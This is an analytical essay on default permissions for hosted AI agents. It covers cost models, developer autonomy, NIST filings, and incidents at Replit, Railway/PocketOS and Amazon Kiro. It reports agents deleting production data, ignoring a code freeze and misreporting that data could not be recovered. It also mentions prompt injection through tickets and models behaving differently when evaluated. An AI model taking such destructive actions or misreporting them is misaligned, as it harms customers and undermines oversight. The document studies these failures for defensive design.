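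The provider's warnings to developers don't reach outsiders whom an agent might harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that if a lawnmower maker warns customers not to mow where there are rocks, the warning shouldn't free the maker from liability to a passer-by hit by a flying rock, or even to the customer. Contracts don't protect outsiders either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract can divide a loss between the provider and the business using the agent, but doesn't allocate anything to the person harmed.

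However, much of the harm falls on the tenant, who therefore has a strong reason to prevent it. If the lamp shop's agent pays wrong refunds, the shop loses the money. A leak would also drive away customers and might lead to a lawsuit. The provider could reasonably let the shop set the refund limit, since the shop bears the loss and knows what a normal refund is.

A tenant acting in its own interest may take too few precautions when most of the loss falls on others. Suppose a leak would cost $200,000 in total, of which the shop would bear only $20,000. With a 1% chance of a leak each year, the shop's expected loss is $200 a year. Spending $500 to close the network would look like a waste of money to the shop in the first year, although it would reduce total expected losses by $2,000. The case for a restrictive default is therefore stronger for settings that let data out of the tenant than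 for settings that mainly put the tenant's own money at risk.

### What buyers reward

A provider soon notices if a strict default drives developers away. A developer whose first agent can't reach a website may give up and try a competitor the same day. The harm from a loose default comes later and falls mostly on tenants and their customers, so a provider that cares about sign-ups has a reason to keep setup easy.

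Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that incentives for the tools and services that connect to agents currently reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that some configurations grant far more access than a task needs. But it argues that market incentives are broadly aligned with better security, because large companies and regulated industries won't use agents for sensitive work without security guarantees and control over their data.

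Both claims can be true because they apply to different buyers. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until the provider offers the controls it wants, while a lamp shop signs up online and accepts the controls already on offer. The bank's demands may explain why products with an administrator tend to have stricter defaults. But a bank with its own security team mostly needs the ability to restrict agents and may not care which settings the provider chooses for everyone else. Its demands therefore give the provider a reason to build limits on agents, but not much reason to turn them on for the lamp shop. Still, once the bank has paid for the feature, the provider can extend it to small customers at little extra cost.

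Buyers also have trouble recognising a safer product. According to Anthropic, there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving, and existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, under conditions unlike real use. A provider that closes its network by default can advertise that, but it can't reliably estimate for customers how many leaks it will prevent.

Insurers might eventually reward safer settings. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. To get the insurance, the company obtained a certificate based on simulated attacks. An insurer that covered thousands of tenants could compare their losses and charge less for agents with a closed network.

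But insurance can also make people less careful (moral hazard). *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance could have this effect unless liability is tied to checks on what constrains the agent. If a policy paid the lamp shop the same amount whatever its settings, the shop would have even less reason to spend $500 on closing its network. And a policy that covers only the shop's losses helps shoppers only if they can make the shop pay for theirs.

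### A model with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers can compare the average cost per tenant of two defaults for one setting, such as network access.

- *q* is the share of tenants that need broad access.
- *s* is the cost of changing the setting properly, in either direction.
- *h* is the share of the other tenants that would harden a permissive default.
- Δp is the extra yearly probability of an incident with broad access.
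- *L* is the loss from an incident, including losses to outsiders.

Under a restrictive default, the tenants that need broad access each pay *s* to loosen it. Under a permissive default, some of the others pay *s* to harden it, and the rest bear the extra risk. Tenants that need broad access bear its risk under either default, so that risk doesn't affect the comparison. Over one year, restriction costs less when:

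q·s < (1−q)(1−h)·Δp·L + (1−q)·h·s

Suppose 40% of tenants need broad access, and 30% of the others would restrict a permissive default themselves. Changing the setting costs $500, and an incident costs $200,000. A restrictive default then costs an average of $200 per tenant. If broad access adds one percentage point to the yearly probability of an incident, a permissive default costs far more, an average of $930. Of that, $90 is the work of restricting access and $840 is expected losses among tenants who don't need broad access but keep it.

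If broad access adds only 0.1%, expected losses fall to $84 and the permissive default costs $174 in total, slightly less than restriction. More than half of the $174 is spent by cautious tenants, who each pay $500 to avoid an expected loss of $200 that year.

The two defaults cost the same when the added risk, Δp, is about 0.13% a year, or one extra incident a year for every 760 or so exposed tenants. A provider can use the model without a precise estimate of Δp, because it only has to judge whether Δp is above or below that level for its tenants. Better models should lower Δp, but *L* rises as companies trust agents with more valuable work.

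The comparison also depends on the period, because tenants pay only once to change the setting but bear the risk every year. At the lower risk, the permissive default would cost $258 over two years, compared with $200 for the restrictive one, provided that the loosened settings needed no further work.

So far, the model assumes that every tenant that needs broad access gets it. Some never will, perhaps because the developer doesn't know that the setting exists or can't get an administrator to change it. The lamp shop's developer might simply conclude that agents can't track parcels. Let *u* be the share of tenants needing access that never loosen the default, and let *V* be the value each loses in a year, after subtracting the incident losses it avoids. The cost of restriction becomes:

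q·[(1−u)·s + u·V]

If one in five of these tenants never loosens the default and each loses $15,000, restriction costs $1,360 per tenant, more than the $930 cost of the permissive default even with the higher risk. Out of 1,000 tenants, the 80 that never loosen the default lose $1.2 million in total, while the 320 that do spend $160,000.

These losses are easy to overlook because a deleted database gets into the news, while nobody reports on an agent that would have been useful if its developer had found the right setting. *V* also excludes any value developers place on being free to experiment.

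The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Unless a row gives a different value, the added risk is 1% and everyone who needs broad access gets it.

| Case | Restrictive default, cost per tenant | Permissive default, cost per tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 | $930 |
| Added risk of 0.1% | $200 | $174 |
| Nobody hardens the permissive default | $200 | $1,200 |
| 95% of tenants need broad access | $475 | $77.50 |
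| One in five tenants needing access never loosens the default | $1,360 | $930 |
| One in ten tenants needing access never loosens the default | $780 | $930 |

The right default can therefore differ between settings on the same platform. Almost every coding agent needs to edit files in its sandbox, so blocking this by default would mostly create work. A default that blocked bulk ticket deletion, however, would get in the way of very few support agents.

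The totals also don't show who bears the costs. Calabresi and Melamed treat distribution as a separate reason for choosing a starting point, because whichever side the rule favours becomes better off. A restrictive default burdens tenants that want more access. A permissive default burdens cautious tenants and whoever suffers the incidents. In the model, a shopper's loss counts the same as an afternoon of a developer's time. Someone who thinks shoppers deserve more protection because they had no choice would favour restriction even if its total cost were slightly higher.

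A provider can lower the cost of a restrictive default by making it easier to loosen. In the last two rows of the table, halving the number of tenants that get stuck is enough to make restriction the cheaper default again. But tenants also need a way to add only the access they require. If everyone who needs broad access gets it, but half of the other tenants need just one more website, spend $500 finding the setting and then open the whole internet, those tenants bear the full risk as well as the cost of the work. Restriction would then cost $950, slightly more than the permissive default. An error message that offers to add only the blocked website could therefore matter as much as the choice of default.

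## Developer autonomy and opt-in access

A restriction's drawbacks may be worth accepting if the alternative is worse. Some developers still object because they think they should decide what an agent may do in their own account, even if they decide badly. This objection combines several complaints, only some of which apply to a default that the customer can reverse.

### Three kinds of freedom

A developer may want different kinds of freedom. One is the freedom to choose any setting. Another is the freedom to choose without the provider pushing them towards one answer. A developer may also want to avoid burdensome procedures, such as forms, waiting periods and requests to an administrator.

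Suppose the lamp shop's sandbox starts with a closed network, and the developer wants the support agent to look up parcels on the courier's website. The provider has steered the developer towards a closed network, but the developer can still add the website. How burdensome that is depends on whether it takes ten seconds or two weeks of emails.

A reversible default preserves freedom of choice as long as somebody in the tenant can reverse it. If only the administrator can, the developer has lost a choice, but the shop made that decision and is answerable for the tickets. The tenant as a whole has the claim to autonomy against the provider, and the provider can respect it by letting the tenant decide who may change which settings.

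*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) is the best-known defence of steering people's choices. They imagine a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line, so the director influences what they eat whichever order she picks. She could try to give customers what they would have chosen anyway, but that is hard to identify when their choices depend on the order. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she may as well put the food that is best for customers first, provided they remain free to take something else. A sandbox's network must likewise start either open or closed, so a provider that leaves it open is also steering developers who never look at the setting.

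The provider could instead refuse to start a session until the developer picks a network mode. In a paper on active choosing, Sunstein points out that forcing people to make a decision they would rather not make is itself paternalistic. He sees considerable appeal in asking people to choose but letting them fall back on a default. This approach would suit the one or two settings that matter most, such as the network. If the provider asked about every setting, setup would become burdensome.

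The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, accept that a default leaves people's freedom to choose "virtually unaffected". But they object that pushing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces their control over their own deliberation. In another passage, which Gingerich (2015) quotes in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, they say a nudge threatens liberty to the extent that it is an attempt to undermine that control.

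This is a good objection to any provider that relies on inattention, but it doesn't favour open defaults. Developers have no occasion to think about network access when everything is open, whereas a closed network refuses the request. If the error message names the blocked website and explains what allowing it would expose, the developer can weigh the reasons and decide. By Hausman and Welch's test, a restriction explained this way respects the developer's judgement more than a silent permission does, but one that shows up only as an unexplained timeout does not.

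The provider's reasons for choosing a default also matter. Friedman, in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argues that an employee who doesn't know which option is better is sensible to accept the default, but only if the employer chose it to suit employees. Once people learn that the government set the default to change their behaviour, they no longer have that reason to accept it. Developers would have similar reason to distrust a provider that opened network access by default to attract sign-ups, or closed it to sell its own connections. If providers published the reason for each default, developers could judge whether to trust it.

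*The Power to Nudge* makes a political version of the complaint, that a government holds "alien control" over citizens when it can steer them in ways they can't control. Tenants can leave a provider more easily than citizens can leave a state, but a company with forty configured agents can't move them quickly, and the provider may change a default without asking. Advance notice of changes and a public record of past defaults would give tenants some control.

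It is also hard to tell whether steering makes anyone better off. Hausman notes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein judge this by people's own preferences, once corrected for error, although behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. For example, a developer might want a closed network after reading about a leak and an open one on the day a demonstration fails.

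Much of the case for restricting agent permissions doesn't depend on the developer's welfare. For example, a default that blocks ticket exports protects shoppers. Sunstein and Thaler call the use of defaults to help vulnerable third parties "libertarian benevolence". A developer's right to take risks doesn't obviously include the right to risk exposing a shopper's home address.

A default that developers can change is most likely to restrict their freedom by making the change burdensome. Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism and the "Yeah, Whatever" Heuristic* describes many of his and Thaler's proposals as "one-click paternalism" because people can opt out with almost no effort. A developer who has to find the right document, edit a role and wait for an administrator has a fair complaint. Extra steps are useful if they inform the developer or bring in someone with the authority to accept the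 risk, but otherwise they only make the product harder to use.

### What the March 2026 filings object to

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked for advice on securing AI agents. It received more than 80 substantive comments in March, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026). Several mostly object to what a government might do, although they defend developers' freedom in terms that seem to apply to defaults.

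Anthropic warns that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. Its own products include chat assistants, browsing agents and kits for building agents, and each needs different controls. This warning is a strong argument against a mandate, which binds every company and may take years to change. A default applies only to one provider's customers, who can override it, and the provider can replace it in the next release. If several providers ship different defaults, they can also help show which designs work best, and Anthropic wants to protect that kind of experimentation.

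CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, wants the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and leave the methods to industry. It compares this approach to aviation regulators' performance-based rules. TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives, draws the same comparison and suggests some outcomes, including least-privilege access and no unauthorised tool calls. Even if the government specifies only outcomes, a provider still has to choose the permissions its software starts with. CCIA's argument leaves that choice to the provider and gives it no reason to avoid a strict default.

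NIST (2026) said that the comments would inform voluntary guidelines. But Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect, because courts, government buyers and insurers start to use them as benchmarks. A critic in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, similarly feared that pension defaults could lead by small steps to compulsory saving with no way to opt out, much as smoking bans spread from aeroplanes to bars and restaurants.

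Cautious defaults could become restrictions that customers can't change. CISA already wants manufacturers to replace many settings with fixed values. But companies also loosen defaults, as Anthropic did when it changed Claude Code to screen commands automatically instead of asking about each one. Anyone who fears a mandate can oppose one if it is proposed, without opposing defaults that customers can change today.

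Mandates and defaults both raise concerns for small developers. ACT (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, says these developers are usually shut out by programmes designed around the resources of a giant company, rather than by explicit rules. It cites a Reuters report that some small suppliers were considering leaving the defence industry because of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification. ACT wants a baseline that most developers can meet, with stricter expectations only for agents in riskier settings. Risk would be measured by the agent's authority (what it can do and reach), regardless of which model it uses.

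Wallsten and Oh Lam found that ACT was the only commenter to raise competition directly. They take the concern seriously but doubt that it is a major problem yet, because no layer of the agent market is concentrated enough for one company to dictate the framework. They worry more that the owner of whichever design a standard adopts will gain a lasting advantage.

A good default can save small developers work, because a team of three gets a narrow role without hiring a security engineer. ACT says the main obstacles for small firms are uncertainty, fragmentation and fixed costs rather than unwillingness to manage risk, and such a default reduces all three. But a small team also has fewer people to work out how to loosen a restriction and may have no separate administrator to ask. ACT's concern is therefore a reason to make loosening simple and free. It does little to justify leaving small firms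 with the broadest permissions, since they are the least equipped to narrow them.

The most serious objection to a provider's own defaults, on grounds of developer autonomy, is that they could make the provider a gatekeeper. In its filing, Anthropic raises this concern about other companies, warning that a few firms could come to control the tools that agents use, and that companies standing between agents and websites could block agents by default or charge for access. TechNet likewise opposes "pay to play" schemes for identifying agents. Both have a commercial interest in open access, because AI companies earn more when their agents can use any website.

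A provider could shut out tool makers in the way Anthropic fears others will shut out agents. If the lamp shop's platform permitted only approved MCP servers, a new company with a better ticket system would lose customers until the provider, which might sell a competing product, approved it. Anthropic keeps a directory of connections it has reviewed but also lets customers add others, which it advises them to try in a sandbox first. The directory is therefore closer to a recommendation than a restriction. A default list can work the same way if the provider publishes its criteria, applies them to its own products, charges nothing for inclusion, and lets customers easily add other servers.

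Several organisations that oppose mandates support building strong security into the product itself. TechNet "strongly supports" secure-by-design principles, including permissions specific to an agent's purpose, and praises them for moving responsibility towards those who build the systems. CCIA wants agents to have the minimum permissions necessary, a person to confirm irreversible actions, and government buyers to favour secure-by-design products. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) lists unsafe configuration among its four main concerns and finds significant gaps in guidance on giving agents access to tools. Anthropic asks NIST to define "secure-by-default" for people who build tools. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that security concerns were holding back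 the adoption of agents.

None of these statements commits a provider to blocking network access by default. A company can endorse least privilege and still expect its customers to restrict permissions themselves. Anthropic's request is about tools built by others, and its own hosted service was giving API users an open network by default in November 2026. But the statements make it hard to cite these filings against restrictive defaults. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) goes much further in *NIST RFI Response*. He says that people should grant each permission explicitly for a defined action, and calls lasting, broad credentials a basic design failure rather than a trade-off for convenience.

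### Who may loosen, and how much

With opt-in access, a capability stays off until an authorised person turns it on. This is a natural compromise because developers who need the capability can have it, and tenants that never thought about it aren't exposed. How well it works depends on who can turn the capability on, how much access it gives, how long that access lasts, and what the person knows when deciding.

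The developer knows what the agent is for, while the administrator knows who may see which data. Requiring the administrator to loosen every restriction would delay small changes, but if developers can loosen everything, they may remove restrictions as soon as they face a deadline. It makes more sense to let developers change settings freely below a ceiling set by the administrator and send requests above it to the administrator. At a small firm, one person may do both jobs, so a platform that required a second approver would lock out the firms that ACT represents. The platform could instead ask the same person to confirm a dangerous change the next day.

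The agent should never be able to loosen its own restrictions, since someone could then hide an instruction to do so in a ticket. Mallah wants permissions that an agent can't pass on, and a cap on how many other agents it can start without new approval from a person.

An opt-in can cover a whole agent, one of its tools, or particular actions within a tool. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that needs to make payments, but not to arbitrary recipients. A lamp shop's agent, for instance, might be allowed to issue refunds only to the card used for the purchase. Anthropic adds that the protocols connecting agents to tools still vary in how well they support such fine distinctions.

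Finer permissions also take more work to manage. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a filing from the AI search company Perplexity, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such permissions need complex policies, which are hard to write, check and maintain at scale. If the shop had six agents, each connected to four servers with 25 functions per server, it would have 600 switches to manage. Li and colleagues suggest starting with roles, as companies do for employees, and adding limits on the total risk an agent can take on. A "support" role could include the usual functions for reading and replying, so the administrator would only have to examine the exceptions.

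Before loosening a default permission, a developer needs to know what the agent tried to do, what the change would expose, and whether a narrower change would be enough. A guide to loosening permissions can cover the general risks, but the best time to inform the developer is when the platform refuses the agent access, because the developer then knows exactly what the agent needs.

### Five ways to open access

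**A master switch** turns everything on at once. It is easy to find and understand, and it works well for deciding whether a company wants agents at all. OpenAI used one this way when it launched workspace agents for Enterprise customers. But it is a bad way to decide what each agent can do. If the lamp shop's developer had to flip such a switch to track parcels, the agent would also be able to export the ticket archive. Most working agents would end up with full access despite the platform's strict default.

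**Per-tool grants** fit the support agent much better. The developer turns on the functions that read tickets, post replies and pay refunds, and leaves export and deletion off. Functions that the ticket company adds later also stay off. But if the function that reads one ticket can read every ticket, the developer has to grant access to all of them or none, unless the platform can restrict the function to the current ticket.

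**Expiring grants** deal with access that people forget to remove. Mallah proposes that permissions lapse by default unless somebody renews them. The lamp shop could allow exports for one day to prepare its annual report, and the agent would lose the permission that night. A system can keep renewing the short-lived credentials that AWS recommends automatically, whereas an expiring grant requires a person to decide again.

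Fixed expiry dates work badly for everyday permissions. If the agent's permission to reply lapsed on a Saturday night, shoppers would hear nothing until Monday. An agent with twelve one-month grants would need 144 renewals a year, and whoever handled them would probably soon approve them without reading. It might be better to let everyday grants lapse only after 90 days without use, and to give rare and dangerous ones short fixed terms. The platform would still have to warn the shop before a grant lapsed, because some important jobs run only once a year.

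**Graduated autonomy** starts an agent with little freedom and adds more as evidence accumulates. Anthropic took a similar approach to releasing its browsing agent, Claude in Chrome. It first released the agent to about a thousand subscribers, then used what it learned to build safeguards before offering it to all paying users. Li and colleagues suggest letting users set a risk level above which the agent must ask, and having systems learn from users' past approvals. At the lamp shop, a clerk might approve every refund at first, then only those above $25, and later only those above $100.

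It is hard to decide what counts as evidence. If the agent made no mistakes in 500 refunds, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.6% by a standard statistical rule. At forty refunds a day, that would be roughly one wrong refund every four days, which the shop could afford if each refund were small. But 500 honest tickets are almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a malicious one, and a clerk's approvals are weak evidence if the clerk has stopped reading. Mallah also notes that some models can recognise when somebody is evaluating them, so good behaviour during a trial may not last. The agent's record is therefore a reason for the shop to raise the refund limit, but not to open the sandbox's network. The shop should also repeat the trial when the model changes.

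**Limits that nobody can waive** are the only one of these designs that makes some settings unavailable to everyone. They are easiest to justify when hardly any customer has a legitimate reason to remove the limit and the harm from removing it would fall on outsiders. Keeping stored tokens out of the sandbox meets both conditions, as does preventing an agent from raising its own limits.

For other risks, the provider can require a limit and let the tenant set it. Li and colleagues recommend that conventional software limit the rate of sensitive operations such as payments and deletions, whatever the model outputs. The lamp shop's own software enforces its $100 limit, but the provider's harness could count refund requests, since they all pass through it. The provider could require each tenant to set a daily maximum for these requests before its agent goes live. The lamp shop might choose 20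 and a large retailer 20,000.

These designs work best together. The shop can use a master switch to turn agents on or off, per-tool grants for ordinary work, and expiry and trial periods only for the permissions they suit. The support agent's permissions might look like this.

| What the developer wants | Who can allow it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Look up parcels on the courier's website | The developer, if the website is under the ceiling | Until 90 days pass without use |
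| Pay refunds of up to $150 without a clerk | The administrator, after reviewing the agent's record | Until the model or the refund tool changes |
| Export tickets for the annual report | The administrator | One day |
| Remove the daily maximum on refunds | Nobody, though the administrator can change the number | Does not apply |
| Let the agent raise its own limits | Nobody | Does not apply |

The developer keeps control of routine work and can get almost everything else by asking. The developer does have to follow more procedure, mostly for changes that could hurt shoppers or cost the shop a lot of money.

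### When a default tightens under existing tenants

Starting with a closed network takes nothing away from a new tenant, but an existing tenant may have built a working agent on an open network, and that agent fails if the provider closes it. Closing the network for existing tenants raises a stronger autonomy complaint than any initial default does, because the provider is changing something the customer already relies on. Some of those customers may have read about the open network, decided that it suited them, and left the setting blank because the default was already what they wanted.

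Applying the new default only to new tenants is the least disruptive option, but it leaves the oldest agents with the broadest access, perhaps for years. Their developers may have changed jobs, and nobody may remember that the setting exists. A provider that considers an open network too dangerous for new customers can't easily justify allowing it for existing ones.

A provider can usually do better by looking at what each agent uses. For 90 days, it could record which connections a closed network would block, without actually blocking them. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 tenants have open networks by default. If 550 of them have agents that contact no outside sites in that time, the provider can close their networks after a warning and disrupt almost nobody. Another 350 use fewer than ten sites each, so the provider can send each tenant a draft list of allowed sites to approve. The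 remaining 100 browse widely, and their administrators can keep the open network by explicitly choosing it.

A draft list shows what an agent did, which may not be what it should do. If an attacker had already compromised the lamp shop's agent, the attacker's website would appear on the list beside the courier's, so somebody at the shop has to read it. The provider could help by marking any site that only one tenant uses. The list would also miss a tax website that the agent visits once a year. The provider could let an administrator restore the old setting for a week with one click, long enough to add the missing site.

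A tenant that deliberately chose open network access has a stronger claim to keep it than one that never chose a setting. When Anthropic changed the starting mode of Claude Code, it left alone the customers who had deliberately picked another mode. To make this distinction, a provider has to record whether a person chose a value or inherited it, which is easy to do from the start and almost impossible to reconstruct later.

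Notice has to reach someone who can act on it. An email to whoever opened the account may go unread, particularly at a small firm, so the provider should also show the warning in the developer's console and in the agent's own error messages. A month's notice may be enough to stop exports that nobody has used, but a hospital that relies on an agent to reorder medicines may need much longer and a test environment for trying the change. If attackers are already exploiting an open default, the provider may have to close it the same day and help customers repair their agents afterwards.

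## Responsibility when a permissive default contributes to harm

When a provider tightens a permissive default after an attack, customers who lost data under the old setting will say that the provider left it open, and the provider will reply that any of them could have changed it. Both can be right, because people use "responsible" to mean several different things.

### Cause, task, blame and liability

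Suppose a hidden instruction in a ticket makes the lamp shop's agent send the whole ticket archive to a stranger. The sandbox had open network access by default, and the shop's developer never looked at the setting.

Causing a harm isn't enough to deserve blame for it. A cause is anything without which the leak wouldn't have happened. The attacker wrote the instruction, the model followed it, the provider left the network open by default, and the developer didn't change that setting. The shop's contact form was also a cause, because the attacker used it to send the ticket, but nobody would criticise a shop for having one.

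The task of preventing the leak belongs to whoever was supposed to take precautions. A contract, a job description or a page of documentation can assign the task. It can also be assigned to whoever could prevent the harm with the least effort or expense. Somebody can do the task well and still fail, as when a security engineer tests a sandbox for months and misses a previously unknown flaw.

Blame depends on what people knew, or could easily have found out, and what they could have done about it. The lamp shop's developer deserves less blame if the provider mentioned the open network only in a table of machine specifications than if the provider asked about it on the setup page. The provider deserves more blame if it had already seen the same leak at ten other tenants.

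Liability means having to pay for the harm or repair it. The company to blame is often liable, but the law can also make a company pay when it did nothing wrong, and a contract can release a careless company from liability.

A provider's statement about who is responsible for an agent's security mostly assigns tasks. After an incident, people tend to read it as settling who is to blame, which is a mistake if the customer had no practical way to do its assigned task because the setting was hidden or didn't exist.

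### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security tasks with their customers under the "shared responsibility model". AWS secures the infrastructure that runs its services, which it calls security "of" the cloud, and customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud. The customer's part varies with the service, and customers must also consider how sensitive their data is and which laws apply. If the lamp shop rents file storage, AWS keeps intruders out of the data centre and the shop decides who may open each file. Kiro's *Privacy and security* (updated in August 2026) applies the same division to Kiro, AWS's coding agent.

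The division works well for file storage because each side secures what it controls. Responsibility for a default is harder to assign because both sides have some control over it: the customer can change it, but the provider chose the value that applies until the customer does.

OpenAI adapts the model to agents in its August 2026 guide for enterprises. When a provider runs the agent platform, responsibility for service security, tenant isolation, infrastructure and access "often shifts toward" the provider. The customer decides who may use the agent, which data and applications it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. A platform that stores credentials has to protect them and enforce the access it provides, while the customer has to constrain, configure and validate "the access it grants".

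OpenAI also says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This is a sensible way to assign oversight, since somebody has to watch over the whole deployment and the lamp shop knows best what its agent is for. But it can't be a rule about blame, because the shop would then be to blame if a flaw in OpenAI's own systems let another tenant read the shop's tickets, even though OpenAI lists tenant isolation among the provider's duties.

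Microsoft also describes security as a shared responsibility in its guidance for Agent Framework, but it leaves secure configuration to developers, who have to validate inputs, secure data flows and configure the tools. By default, every tool runs without a person's approval, but Microsoft advises developers to require approval for risky ones, such as those that make purchases or delete things. Microsoft sets no limit on how many requests an agent can make, because it doesn't know what is reasonable for each developer's purpose.

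That is a fair reason for a toolkit, where developers write the tools and decide where the program runs. It is weaker for a hosted service, where the provider supplies the shell and the network. Microsoft also chooses cautious defaults elsewhere in the framework. Logs omit sensitive data unless a developer chooses to include it, and the framework treats text of unspecified origin as untrusted user input. Microsoft could make those choices without knowing each customer's business because they suit almost everyone.

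Both companies say who should configure an agent, but neither says who is responsible for a setting that nobody configured. Suppose the lamp shop uses OpenAI's Agents API and leaves the network setting blank, so the sandbox can connect anywhere. It isn't clear whether the shop "granted" that access. If starting the agent with its default settings counts as granting access, the shop is responsible for defaults it had never heard of, and OpenAI could add to the shop's duties overnight by making another default permissive. If granting access requires a decision by someone at the shop, the shop didn't grant it, and OpenAI's guide doesn't specify who should have restricted it.

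A provider could fill this gap by stating in its list of responsibilities that it chose the default permissions and must be able to justify them. Guidewire's table of controls comes close to doing this.

### Replit's single database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent, which creates apps from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data. SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit had control over nearly everything that went wrong because it runs the agent and also hosts the finished apps and their databases.

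Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing may change, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and SaaStr found that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit's platform.

The default that mattered was the use of a single database for both development and live customer data. Replit confirmed in the announcement of its later fix, which PulseAugur reproduces, that apps had worked this way until then. An agent experimenting with a new feature could therefore delete real records.

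Lemkin couldn't simply have picked a safer setting. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a thread on Replit's forum, a customer who wanted separate environments learned that Replit didn't directly support them and got suggestions for setting them up by hand. A professional programmer might manage that, but Replit's agent is meant for people who don't program, and only Replit could have changed the default for them.

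Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. In its own account, SaaStr raises the possibility that it was at fault, but replies that it never thought the databases would be the same.

Most of the blame seems to belong to Replit, which knew how its databases worked and had customers asking for something better. Lemkin may deserve a little of it. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code during the freeze. If that began before the deletion, Lemkin had evidence that instructions weren't stopping the agent and still left it with access to real records.

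Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Within 72 hours, Masad had announced separate databases for development and live data. The separation began as a test feature that gave new apps a development database by default, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

Replit has now replaced a loose default with a mandate, in the terms used earlier. It doesn't let the agent modify the production database, and the agent can read only a copy of it. A person can edit the live data by hand after turning editing on. If the agent deletes a column from the development database, the live database loses that column only when somebody publishes the app and approves the change, after Replit has flagged what might be lost.

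Some older apps got less protection because they use an older type of development database, and their owners have to create the separate production database themselves when they publish. Until 8 June 2026, when Replit shut down shared databases of that type, an app and its copy could also share one. The mandate covers only databases that Replit manages, so a customer who connects another company's database probably has to restrict the agent's access separately.

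### Railway's tokens and delete command

In the PocketOS case, the agent ran in Cursor and the database was on Railway, so no single company controlled everything. Two of Railway's defaults contributed to the deletion. One gave the token access to far more than web domains, and the other made deletions through Railway's API take effect immediately.

PocketOS's founder and Railway disagree about whether every Railway token gives full access. In Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written before Railway recovered the data, the founder complains that every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway says it offers narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or a single environment within it. PocketOS had one that covered its entire account. Railway concedes that its setup process didn't make the right choice obvious,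 and that the "path of least resistance" led to too much access.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because none of Railway's ordinary tokens could be limited to managing domains. PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token, but even that would probably have been unsafe to leave in a file.

PocketOS could not turn off immediate deletion. Railway lets administrators disable certain actions for their staff, but when it published its account of the incident, this feature had only two policies, both about making services publicly reachable. Railway's reason for the old behaviour was that automated scripts relied on commands running when sent, and the agent's request looked the same as a script's.

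PocketOS did control its backups. Crane objects that Railway stored them in the same volume, or storage unit, as the live data. But Railway had stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. A company whose customers rely on it to open for business each morning should have had a recent copy somewhere else. Railway kept off-site copies for disasters, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

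Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Tom's Hardware thought Railway's later account appeared to admit some culpability. Railway's customers were divided. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply says that anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine, while another comment asks for keys with narrower access.

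The agent also produced what Crane calls a confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. Replit's agent had written something similar, describing "a catastrophic failure on my part". These texts are poor evidence, because a model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data still existed. Blaming an agent also leaves the token and the delete command unchanged. Crane similarly argues that a system prompt is only advice and that enforcement has to be in the interface and the tokens.

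Railway changed one of the two defaults, immediate deletion, and now delays the deletion of backups as well. It promised only to review how customers create tokens.

### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon's case is the most disputed. In December 2025 an AWS service failed after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. The Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, cited four people familiar with the matter who described a 13-hour interruption that began when Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the interruption brief. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it.

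Amazon attributed the failure to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that an AWS spokesperson said users need to configure which actions Kiro can take.

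This defence conflates two settings. The role determined what anyone using the engineer's access could do to the service, while Kiro's approval setting determined whether a person had to agree first. An overly broad role explains how the deletion was possible, but not why the approval prompt failed to stop it. The engineer may have approved the deletion, or may earlier have told Kiro to trust commands of that kind; Amazon hasn't said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, which suggests that nobody was reviewing each step.

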